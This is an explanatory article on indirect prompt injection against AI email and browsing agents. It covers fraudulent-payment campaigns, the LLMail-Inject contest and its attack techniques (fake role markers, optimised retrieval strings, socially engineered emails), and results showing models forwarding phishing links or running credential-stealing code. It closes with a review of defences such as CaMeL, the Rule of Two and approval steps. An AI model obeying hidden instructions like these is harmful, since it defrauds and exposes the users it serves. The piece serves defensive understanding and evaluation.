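OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes two further campaigns. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden instructions for AI agents to make payments the user hadn't authorised or to trust fake sites. When an agent can make payments, the attacker doesn't need to deceive a person, such as an accounts clerk, because the same software reads the instruction and sends the money.

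According to the entry, the campaigns caused financial losses. If so, they would be among the few known cases in which an injection cost an ordinary user money. But the claim comes from a summary labelled in the database as AI-generated, which gives no amount and identifies no victim, and the OECD warns that the entries don't represent its official views. A model summarising a report about fraudulent payments could easily have presented a risk of losses as actual losses. The entry is therefore weak evidence that anyone lost money, though it is a reason to look for victims.

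A website with an instruction on it is also weaker evidence than a completed payment, because the criminal can leave the page online for months at little cost even if no agent with access to a payment card ever visits.

### How common are the attacks, and who has lost money?

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many emails contain instructions for assistants. Bertiger and Wescott say Sublime sees injection "in headline form" less than 1 per cent of the time. They don't specify what the percentage is of, but they seem to mean the injections that Sublime detects. If so, such attacks are a small share of injections, which are themselves a small share of malicious mail. They expected attacks on mail agents to stay rare until such agents became normal, and suggested that developers' precautions had also pushed criminals towards other methods.

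Victims are even rarer. In May 2026, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. Neither of the October campaigns added to that number, as far as published accounts show.

Almost all of this evidence comes from Sublime, Barracuda, StrongestLayer, Darktrace, Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft, which all sell protection. Sublime published an announcement headed *Stop email prompt injection to safely enable AI agents in the inbox* on 21 October, the day before it saw the invoice campaign. The timing gave Sublime an extra reason to publicise the campaign, though it doesn't make the campaign less real.

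Statements that don't help sell products therefore deserve more weight. For example, Wescott said that the hidden text had not been seen to work, and Darktrace said that there were few victims. Microsoft could have published its 2.37 million as a count of suspected injections, but explained that the sampled messages contained none.

The companies could also be missing attacks, because they count only the emails that their detectors catch, and detectors are best at catching invisible characters, tiny text and phrases addressed to an AI. The email that Aim Labs used in EchoLeak was worded as a request to a person, and Forcepoint's forged thread used visible text. Attacks that copied either method might not be counted. The injections found so far may therefore be the clumsier ones, but the published figures don't show how many better ones exist.

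Losses could also go uncounted because companies report them as another kind of fraud. If an agent had forwarded one of the $88,000 invoices and the accounts department had paid it, the company would probably have reported a business email compromise. Its investigators would have found a message from the controller's account and might have assumed that the controller sent it. They would have learned otherwise only by checking the agent's records for an email that nobody had asked it to forward.

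## How often assistants obey: a public contest and current tests

Sublime published what several models wrote about the October invoices, but didn't report how often any of them obeyed. Measuring that rate takes many attempts at the same task. Microsoft collected 461,640 attempts between December 2024 and April 2025, in a contest where 839 people tried to make a simulated mail assistant send an email that its user hadn't asked for. The contest's models are now old, but the organisers recorded each stage at which an attack could fail.

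### A contest to fool a mail assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with a made-up mailbox, a scripted user and an assistant that had a tool for sending mail. Each attempt was one email, and it succeeded if no defence flagged that email and the assistant sent a particular message to a particular address. Participants couldn't see the assistant's answer, but after every attempt they learned which stages they had passed. A real attacker could get such feedback only from a test account. Participants also knew in general how the defences worked and could try again without penalty.

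There were four scenarios:

- The user asked for a summary of the two latest emails, one of them malicious.
- The user asked for a summary of the ten latest, with the malicious email in the middle.
- The user asked about a project, and the assistant searched for the ten most relevant emails. The attacker's email had to be among them.
- The user asked about a budget. The attacker's email had to come up in the search, and the assistant had to send out a profit forecast from someone else's message.

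The organisers combined each scenario with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Microsoft's Phi-3, and with five defences. "Spotlighting" marks outside text by replacing its spaces with other characters, and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. Prompt Shield, a Microsoft classifier, examines the wording of an email. TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the email, to see whether the model's task has changed. The fourth defence, an "LLM judge", is a language model that the organisers asked to flag injections. The fifth combines the other four.

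Phi-3 often obeyed a direct order, while GPT-4o mini usually obeyed only when the injected text seemed to be part of the task, such as an invented conversation that discussed the email and suggested next steps. The best teams often imitated the markers that open a user's turn, which fits what Ye and colleagues found about role tags.

### Where the attempts failed

In the first phase, participants made about 371,000 attempts. The malicious email reached the model in 362,000 of them, and the rest went as follows (figures rounded):

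| Stage reached | Email not flagged | Email flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Email reached the model | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Assistant used the mail tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Address was also right | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Content was also right | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Fewer than 1 per cent of attempts succeeded completely. Without the detectors, the number of successes would have been about eight times as high.

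The assistant used the mail tool for 19 per cent of the flagged emails and 4 per cent of the others. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off for the attacker, since wording strong enough to influence the model is also easier to detect. Part of the gap may instead come from spotlighting, which flags nothing. Phi-3 with spotlighting almost never sent an email in the longer scenarios, possibly because it couldn't make sense of the altered text.

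Participants submitted many rough drafts and could spend hundreds of attempts on one difficult combination, so the 1 per cent does not measure how often a real assistant would obey. The organisers therefore also counted the share of teams that eventually solved a combination they had attempted. In the budget scenario with GPT-4o mini, 60 per cent of teams got past the classifier, 53 per cent past spotlighting, 44 per cent past TaskTracker and 32 per cent past the judge. About one team in six got past all the defences combined.

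Some defences also took more attempts to beat than others. Averaged over the scenarios, successful teams made 89 attempts before their first success against the classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the judge. The number varied enormously between teams, and the averages exclude teams that gave up.

Attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded least often when it had only two emails to read. A request to summarise a full inbox may therefore be riskier than a request about one message, even if both include the same malicious email. The Morris II tests showed the opposite pattern: Gemini copied the worm less reliably as the number of emails grew. But the tasks differed, since the worm had to get the model to reproduce a long passage in its answer, whereas an attack in the contest had to trigger one tool call.

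### The second phase, and the same attacks on newer models

For the second phase, the organisers improved the classifier, TaskTracker and the judge's instructions, and blocked earlier attacks and close paraphrases of them. Participants made another 90,916 attempts, and none got past the full set of defences on GPT-4o mini.

That is the defenders' best result in the contest, but the second phase used only the two summary scenarios, including the two-email one that had been hardest on GPT-4o mini. It did not test whether the defences could stop an attacker from stealing a figure from another message. The organisers also changed so many things at once that they can't tell which change made the difference.

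They also replayed the 25,323 first-phase emails that had made a model use the mail tool, to see how many each detector would catch. The judge caught 99.4 per cent, and the two versions of the classifier caught 60 and 68 per cent. Yet almost a third of the teams had beaten the judge in the budget scenario. Those teams kept rewriting their emails until one got through, while most of the replayed emails were not written to evade the judge. Testing against a fixed set of attacks generally understates what an attacker who adapts can do.

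Newer models resisted the replayed attacks better, though not as well as earlier tests had suggested. The attacks worked 58 per cent of the time on GPT-4o, 47 per cent on GPT-5 mini, 23 per cent on GPT-5 with reasoning set to high, and 32 per cent on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection. In the earlier tests, which mostly rely on a few templates, attacks had worked less than 5 per cent of the time on SecAlign and at most 0.2 per cent on GPT-5.

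Finally, the researchers had GPT-5.4 sort the successful second-phase attacks into 12 families and write 500 new ones. Of these, 90 (18 per cent) worked on GPT-5.4 mini and 10 (2 per cent) on GPT-5.2. The researchers did not have GPT-5.4 revise the failures, so these rates are closer to a lower bound than an upper bound. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

### Getting the email in front of the model

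The contest was generous to attackers about retrieval. Two scenarios always included the malicious email, and in the other two the participants knew what the user would ask about. An attack on a real mailbox succeeds only if both things happen:

chance of success = chance of retrieval × chance that the assistant obeys what it has retrieved

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) focus on the first factor. They used 11 public document collections, ranging from 26,000 scientific texts to 8.8 million web passages, with 100 ordinary questions for each. For each question, they added one malicious document and checked whether a search by meaning ranked it in the top five results.

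A bare instruction never made the top five in any collection. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the instruction was an order to answer "Yes" to everything, which was unrelated to the questions and which no sensible attacker would send. In the contest, once people knew the topic, they got their emails retrieved in the great majority of cases, evidently without much trouble.

Copying the expected question into the document helped, but on the hardest collection it worked only about 20 per cent of the time. Chang and colleagues then had a program search for a short string of tokens (words and word fragments) to put in front of the instruction. The program tries thousands of random strings, measures how close each brings the document to the question, and makes new strings that resemble the best ones. Five to ten tokens made retrieval almost certain in most collections, and around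 15 raised the retrieval rate above 80 per cent in the harder ones. With OpenAI's embedding model, the search cost 21 cents per question.

To reach the top five, the malicious document only has to be closer to the question than the fifth-best genuine one. The size of the collection made no visible difference, so ten years of email isn't necessarily harder to attack than ten weeks. How closely the genuine documents matched the question did matter. In the collection of 8.8 million passages, the fifth-best genuine result had an average similarity to the question of 0.75 when the attack worked and up to 0.82 when it failed. An employee is therefore better protected when asking about a project with hundreds of closely related emails than about something nobody has written much about.

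The attacker still has to guess the question but not its exact wording, because rephrasing it usually reduced the success rate by less than 10 per cent. The choice of embedding model is a bigger obstacle. A string made for one small model worked only 10 per cent of the time on OpenAI's, while strings made for OpenAI's worked 74 per cent of the time on average across the models tested. Many products also combine search by meaning with keyword search, or re-sort the results before the assistant reads them. Chang and colleagues didn't test the attack on such systems, so their near-perfect success rates may not apply to Copilot or Gemini.

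### What the assistant did with the retrieved email

The researchers then tested complete attacks, using one Enron employee's mailbox and ten questions that such an employee might ask. One malicious email contained the optimised string, the expected question and an instruction. The assistant could search the mail, look up contacts, send messages and run programs.

Retrieval succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time, so the differences in the table come almost entirely from whether the assistant obeyed. Each figure is a percentage of 50 runs.

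| What the instruction asked for | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer to the user | 16 | 4 |
| Put a phishing link in an outgoing email | 84 | 74 |
| Copy the instruction into that email as well | 18 | 64 |
| Send a phishing link to all the user's contacts | 98 | 84 |
| Run a program that steals login keys | 2 | 22 |
| The same, with several agents sharing the work | 80 | 36 |

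How often each model obeyed depended too much on the task for a single rate to describe it. GPT-4o hardly ever ran the program but almost always mailed the phishing link to everyone. Chang and colleagues explain that it was less likely to act on text that looked harmful, such as program code, and more likely to complete ordinary office tasks. Sending email is such a task, and it is the one that helps someone running a phishing campaign.

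The last row shows how much the surrounding system matters. GPT-4o lost most of its caution when one agent read the mail and another ran programs. In that setup, the second agent received the program from the first and never saw the email it came from.

The two factors in the formula also affect each other. GPT-4o mini executed the program in 4 per cent of runs when the researchers put the bare instruction straight into its input, and in 22 per cent when the instruction came with the text that had got it retrieved. Tests that skip retrieval ignore the chance that the email is never retrieved, and they can also give the wrong obey rate.

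### Results for current models

AI companies now publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The scores have improved a lot, but they are easy to misread.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 (*System Card*, 2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the model failed in all 129 test scenarios when it ran as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded in 2.0 per cent of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT firm ctsd, gives Opus 5 a failure rate of 4.8 per cent against instructions injected through material such as web pages, PDFs and email attachments.

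The same model's rates of 0, 2.0 and 4.8 per cent may all be correct, because the tests differ. The zero is also uncertain. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that users face, a true rate of 2.3 per cent would still produce no successes about one time in 20.

For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, ctsd gives 8.5 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent for Opus 5 on the same measure. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October results for a related model, GPT-6 Sol. It resisted 97.13 per cent of indirect attacks, so about one in 35 worked. That rate is about a third of Astra's, but the two are comparable only if they come from the same test.

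Both OpenAI models also resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections, but this figure is the least relevant to a mail assistant, which mostly faces indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same gap between direct and indirect injections in the preceding generation of models.

The success of attacks on older Claude models depended heavily on what the assistant was doing. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment with no extra safeguards. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards.

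VentureBeat reported that an automated attacker that adapted to its failures succeeded in 7.03 per cent of single attempts on coding tasks against Opus 4.8, a later model, and that safeguards cut this to 2.09 per cent. The coding figures are much worse than those for Anthropic's earlier model, but a harder test is a more likely explanation than a weaker model. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best Gray Swan result so far, while its scores on coding and computer use fell between those of two earlier models.

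These figures will date quickly. The results above don't cover OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 or the newer model Anthropic announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). They also don't measure a complete mail assistant, with its own search, filters and approval steps. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had "saturated" the common tests, meaning the tests are too easy for them, and it trained a separate model to look for new attacks.

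### A small rate and many attempts

Suppose an assistant obeys 0.5 per cent of the injected instructions it reads. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

or 39 per cent. After 1,000 attempts it is over 99 per cent.

This matters most when one success is enough. A criminal who wants to get into a particular company can write to 100 employees and needs only one of their assistants to obey. For a mass mailing, the same rate adds little because ordinary phishing catches many more people. In the hypothetical campaign described earlier, an obey rate of 0.5 per cent would increase the number of victims by only 1.5 per cent.

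Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times. One strong attack worked 4.7 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have risen to 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100, but the actual figures were 33.6 and 63 per cent. The gap is even larger for Opus 4.6 on screen tasks, where a single attempt worked 17.8 per cent of the time. Independent attempts would have passed a 78.6 per cent success rate by the eighth, but reaching that rate took 200 attempts.

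The likely reason is that some tasks are easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so most of the later attempts are on the nearly impossible ones. Similarly, if the 100 employees all use the same assistant and get the same email, a wording that fails on one will probably fail on many of the others, so the real chance of a success is below 39 per cent.

However, the same dependence can help an attacker who tests in private. Two assistants might both obey 0.5 per cent of the time on average, but the first obeys at random, whatever the wording, while the second always obeys one wording in 200 and never obeys the rest. An attacker who tries 100 different wordings has about a 39 per cent chance of a success with either. A wording that succeeds with the first assistant still has only a 0.5 per cent chance of working on the next victim, whereas one that succeeds with the second will work on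 every victim who uses that assistant.

Real assistants are somewhere in between. The contest suggests that good wordings keep some of their effect, since emails written to work against GPT-4o mini and Phi-3 also worked against GPT-4o more than half the time. A criminal would use the best wording they have found, so the obey rate in a real campaign may be much higher than the average in a system card. Vendors can lower that rate by blocking the wording once they see it.

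### Phishing with no instruction for the assistant

An assistant might also fall for phishing as a person might. Suppose a user tells an agent to deal with the morning's email, and one message is a fake bank notice asking the customer to sign in. If the agent opens the link and enters the saved password, it has done roughly what the user asked. A model could score perfectly on injection tests and still make this mistake, because the email contains no instructions aimed at an AI.

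Neither the contest nor Chang and colleagues tested this, but some of the contest's successful emails come close. One reads like a note from a stressed colleague who offers pizza and beer in return for sending a confirmation before the boss gets angrier. It mentions the assistant's tool only as a friendly reminder. Text classifiers had trouble detecting this kind of email, as Microsoft's did with EchoLeak.

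Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that future detectors should consider whom a request is addressed to, whether it fits the current task, and whether the user asked for it. This should work well against the pizza email when the user wanted only a summary. It would work less well against the fake bank notice, because the notice is addressed to the user and answering it is part of dealing with the mail, which the user asked for. To catch it, the agent has to spot the signs a careful person would, such as a web address that doesn't belong to the bank.

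An agent could be better at spotting phishing than people are, since it can check every address and doesn't get tired, but the evidence so far is limited. Some of the models in Sublime's tests recommended reporting the fake invoice, but the hidden instruction gave them a reason to, and they might have accepted the same invoice without it. GPT-4o readily sent a phishing link to a whole address book, though it refused to run a suspicious program. This is some evidence that agents aren't better, but GPT-4o is an old model and the link was part of an injection.

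A fair test would give the same mixture of genuine and fraudulent emails, with no injected text, to people working alone and to people using an agent. It would need to count both the frauds each group missed and the genuine messages it rejected. An agent that treated every request for payment as fraud would catch all the fake invoices, but it would be useless to an accounts department because it would also reject the real ones.

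## Limiting what a deceived assistant can do

Even the best current models follow some injected instructions, so several research groups restrict what the surrounding software lets the model do. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL builds on Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which proposes splitting an assistant between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never receives text from outside. The quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as "summary 1", so the privileged model can have the answer displayed without reading it.

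This stops an email from choosing the assistant's actions, but the email can still change the details of those actions. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows its plan but sends the document to the attacker.

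CaMeL deals with this by having the privileged model write the whole plan as a short program, using only the user's request. A special interpreter runs the program and attaches a label to every value in it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes the label as a record of where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a rule that allows or denies the call.

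Values made from other values inherit their restrictions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out how such systems usually work. If the assistant makes *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* is untrusted if either of them is, and

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla are allowed to read a contract, and Ben, Carla and David are allowed to read a price list. A summary of both may go only to Ben and Carla, who are allowed to read both. This check on recipients doesn't depend on how an email is worded, so rewording the email doesn't help the attacker.

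### One invoice email

Consider a fake invoice like those Sublime found in October 2026, with a hidden line telling AI agents to forward it to an address that looks like accounts payable. If the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, CaMeL's plan has three steps:

1. Fetch this morning's messages.
2. Have the quarantined model summarise them.
3. Show the summary to the user.

The hidden line may fool the quarantined model completely, but that model can't forward anything, and the interpreter runs only these three steps.

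Now suppose the user asks the assistant to forward the invoice to whatever accounts address the email gives. This plan includes a forwarding step, and the attacker can supply the address, but the interpreter has labelled that address as coming from a stranger's email. If the rule permits forwarding only to addresses the user has approved, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user. A rule that trusted every address at the target's company would have let the October invoice through, because the address was at that company.

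CaMeL does not protect the summary itself. The quarantined model can write that the chief executive has approved the invoice, and the interpreter will show this to the user because the user is allowed to read it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's designers explicitly left such harms out of its aims. The false password warning in Gmail and the wrong invoice amount in Forcepoint's tests would also get through. The labels could help if the mail program used them to show which statements came from a first-time sender, but they can't show whether a statement is true.

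### What the protection costs

Researchers usually measure how much these limits hinder an assistant with AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, Slack and travel accounts. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals, which testers combine into hundreds of cases. Narisetty and colleagues report that in the original test, an assistant protected by CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended assistant, and no attacks of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. The protected assistant used nearly three times as many tokens.

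Later tests found a much larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the SecureClaw system. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison and had an interest in the outcome, but an independent test on banking tasks also found a large loss. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL blocked every attack with its rules switched on and completed 18 of 48 attempts, about half as many as with the rules off.

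Most of the protection in the banking tests came from the plan. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. For example, an instruction to transfer money can't succeed if the user only asked for a list of recent payments. The rules on data matter for the other 47 combinations.

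The Slack tasks raise more doubt about whether the rules are worth the loss of usefulness. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Garby et al., 2026) reports that all 105 attacks failed against both CaMeL and a newer system even without the rules. Turning the rules on reduced the newer system's completed tasks from 15 of 21 to 8, and CaMeL completed 7. The rules therefore stopped no additional attacks in this test, though they might stop attacks it didn't include.

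AgentDojo also suits CaMeL unusually well. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the assistant to change its plan after reading something. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this and include helpful instructions along the way, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites their finding that CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model they tried. No attacks succeeded either, but that means little when the assistant completes no tasks.

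If a user asks the assistant to "deal with this morning's mail", for example, it can't know whether it needs the calendar, address book or payment system until it has read the messages. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences, because a stranger's text has to influence what the assistant does.

### Attempts to recover the lost tasks

FIDES, a system from 2025, lets the planning model open outside text when necessary. After that, the software restricts the model's actions because an attacker may have influenced its decisions. Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. It gives the planning model the rules so that the model can avoid opening risky text unnecessarily. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than FIDES without human approval, and reduced the number of approvals by up to nearly half.

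PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email. If a colleague sends a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve them all at once instead of one by one. But the email could contain an eleventh item in white text, which the user would approve without seeing. Approving a whole email is safe only if the mail program shows the user exactly what the model will read.

Garby and colleagues addressed a different weakness, gaps in CaMeL's labelling. A program can reveal a secret by leaving something unchanged. For example, if a program clears a marker only when a bank balance is low, an uncleared marker reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL labels the marker as secret only if the program clears it. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language with a computer-checked proof that its labels cover such cases, and used the language to build an agent called RANDORI.

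RANDORI completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its rules, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked it to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's original evaluation had a failure of the same kind. RANDORI can block this attack, but only by also refusing to pay honest bills by following instructions in a file. Much invoice fraud works like this. If the user has told the assistant to pay what the invoice says, a label showing where the invoice came from won't reveal that the invoice is false.

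Protection can also fail when several agents share the work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of three agents its own copy of CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applications from a database that contained an injection. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the data to an outsider. When the researchers passed outside data separately from instructions, none of the attacks in their version of AgentDojo succeeded.

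Their results also suggest that CaMeL interferes less with task completion when the model is better. On a separate set of professional tasks, it reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. However, without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the AgentDojo version. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the attacks, which were fixed in advance, more than the model.

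Assistants that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because a planner that can't see the screen can't determine what to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a compromise based on FIDES, in which the planner may check yes-or-no facts about the screen. The software limits the number of steps, because enough yes-or-no answers could reveal the whole screen to the planner.

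Researchers have tested few of these systems against an attacker who adapts to them. Narisetty and colleagues ran such a test on Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack written to get around it did no better, succeeding 2.6 per cent of the time. But they used a small model and a single hand-written attack. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed from 45 to 27 per cent.

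### The Rule of Two and the mail assistant

Meta offers developers a simpler test than CaMeL. Its Agents Rule of Two lists three properties:

- A: the assistant processes untrusted input.
- B: it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An assistant may have any two of these in one session. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise it.

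A mail assistant that reads strangers' messages (A), searches private mail (B) and sends replies (C) has all three properties. Removing A means the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. A sales office would lose its new customers, and this would still not stop a fraudster who writes from a supplier's hacked account. Removing B leaves an assistant with no access to information about its user's affairs, which might suit a public enquiries address but not a personal mailbox.

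The remaining option is to restrict C. Meta suggests limiting the assistant to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. This is the sensible choice for most people, and it would stop a stranger's email from making the assistant send the mailbox to an outside address. However, a list of trusted recipients that included colleagues might not stop the October invoice. Meta also acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent false information in an answer, and that users may confirm a warning without thinking.

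The rule applies to one session at a time, so an assistant could sort strangers' mail in one session and write to colleagues in another. This works only if nothing harmful carries over between sessions, so the developer would have to treat the assistant's long-term memory as untrusted input too.

### Simpler measures

Most developers won't rebuild their assistant around CaMeL, but they can adopt cheaper protections.

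Microsoft recommends **stripping invisible characters** from mail before it reaches a filter or an AI assistant. This has few drawbacks, although removing the characters indiscriminately would turn some flag emojis into plain black flags. The software should record the characters before deleting them, so that filters can still use them as a warning sign. Stripping does not remove visible instructions or those hidden in other ways.

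**Injection classifiers.** Narisetty and colleagues cite a study in which attackers adapted to twelve published defences, including classifiers, and beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Classifiers can also block too much. On Li and colleagues' tasks, two filters mistook so many helpful instructions for attacks that the assistant completed almost nothing. OpenAI argues that recognising a well-written injection is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Classifiers can still catch crude attempts, but a mailbox needs other defences as well.

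**Blocking outside images and links** closes the route that EchoLeak used, provided the developer checks what the permitted addresses do with a request. ChatGPT has a more selective version, Safe Url, which checks outgoing requests for information from the conversation. If it finds any, it either shows the user what would be sent or blocks the request. Neither version affects emails that the assistant sends with its own mail tool.

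**Removing the send tool.** Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a connector that gives an assistant access to a Proton Mail account. In its "organise" setting, the assistant can file and draft messages but has no tools for sending them. The developer reasons that an attacker might talk a model out of a refusal, but the model still can't use a tool it doesn't have. This is the most dependable measure on the list for preventing the assistant from emailing stolen mail to an attacker. An injection could still make the assistant file a genuine warning from the bank where the user won't see it.

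**Approved recipients.** The same connector blocks email to an address that has appeared only in the text of a message or in an attachment. It accepts addresses from the sender, recipient, copy and reply-to lines. This stops a stranger's email from getting the assistant to forward invoices to an address given only in its text. However, the stranger's own address is in the sender line, so the attacker can ask for the invoices in a reply instead. Limiting recipients to people the user has already written to would close this gap, but the user would have to approve each new correspondent.

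**Asking the user.** Considus' developer calls the connector's own confirmation step "a speed bump and not a wall", because the assistant itself reports whether the user has agreed. A deceived assistant could report an agreement that never happened, so the confirmation needs to come from a part of the program that the model can't control.

### Do people read approval requests?

The best evidence is the test mentioned earlier, in which developers refused only 13.6 per cent of attacks. If mail users refused attacks at the same rate, an approval step would reduce the assistant route's victims in the invented phishing campaign only from 45*q* to about 39*q*. Mail users might do better, but none of the studies of these defences measured this.

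People are less likely to read carefully when they are tired or repeating a task. Willison, discussing CaMeL, warns that people who are constantly asked for approval may start approving everything. He also notes that the security researcher Troy Hunt had recently fallen for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

A better design can at least ask users for approval less often. *Flowsh* (2026) presents a system that tracks data as CaMeL does, for agents that run commands. In 39 of the 45 attacks that reached the model, the system's first approval request was for the attack itself. A user who hasn't just approved a dozen harmless requests seems more likely to read that one. But when the researchers denied every request, the share of office-type tasks completed fell from 88.2 to 58.8 per cent. Many requests were therefore for legitimate work, and regular users would get used to approving them.

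Kolluri and colleagues also count how many approvals an assistant needs, and assume that people approve the right ones. Neither study tested whether people notice an attack. A useful experiment would mix a few malicious approval requests into a week of ordinary ones and vary what the requests show. "Send to this address, which appears only in an email from a stranger" gives the user more information than "Send?", and CaMeL's labels contain what is needed to write it.

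Approval can also come too late. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that the assistant may already have read sensitive records before its final message comes up for approval, and those records might leak by another route.

### Training against deception

OpenAI describes prompt injection as a form of social engineering, like phishing. It says the most effective injections increasingly resemble ordinary deception, and that most of the attacks on ChatGPT that it knows of fail because training leads the model to refuse. It expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist such manipulation better than a person would. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes how OpenAI trains an automated attacker to find new injections, then trains the assistant to resist them.

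The best argument for putting training first is that it can help in cases that CaMeL doesn't cover. Restricting tools won't help with a false sentence in a summary, or with an invoice that the user has told the assistant to pay. Someone has to notice that the amount is wrong or that the supplier has never used this bank before, and a well-trained model or clerk might.

Willison objects that blocking 99 per cent of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1 per cent. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025), and it recommends limiting the damage from attacks that succeed. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) welcomes a paper by 11 researchers that goes further and proposes agents that deliberately can't carry out arbitrary tasks.

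The way companies guard against fraud also supports limiting the assistant. They train their accounts staff, but they also require call-backs and second signatures, which work even when a clerk believes a fraudulent email. Limits on the assistant can likewise prevent theft and unwanted forwarding when the assistant has been deceived, so they are worth keeping even as models become harder to fool. For false invoices, the most dependable check may be outside the assistant, in a payment system that rejects any invoice without a matching order.

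### What users had by late 2026

The leading companies have mostly deployed the simpler measures. Microsoft's Defender for Office 365 scans incoming mail for injections, and the early-access version of Copilot that can send email shows the user each draft before sending it. Google added similar defences to Gemini after the calendar attacks. Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's PRUDENTIA do more to separate planning from reading, but their published results come from benchmarks, not from Gemini or Copilot.

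ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), is the strictest option. It limits or turns off live web access, images in answers, file downloads, agent mode and live connections to other services. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. It is optional, and OpenAI says most users don't need it.

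Lockdown Mode is meant to stop data from leaving ChatGPT. But OpenAI says on its help page, quoted by Willison (2026), that an injection in a file or a stored web page could still make an answer wrong. Willison likes the design because it relies on fixed rules instead of another model's judgement, but he infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief.

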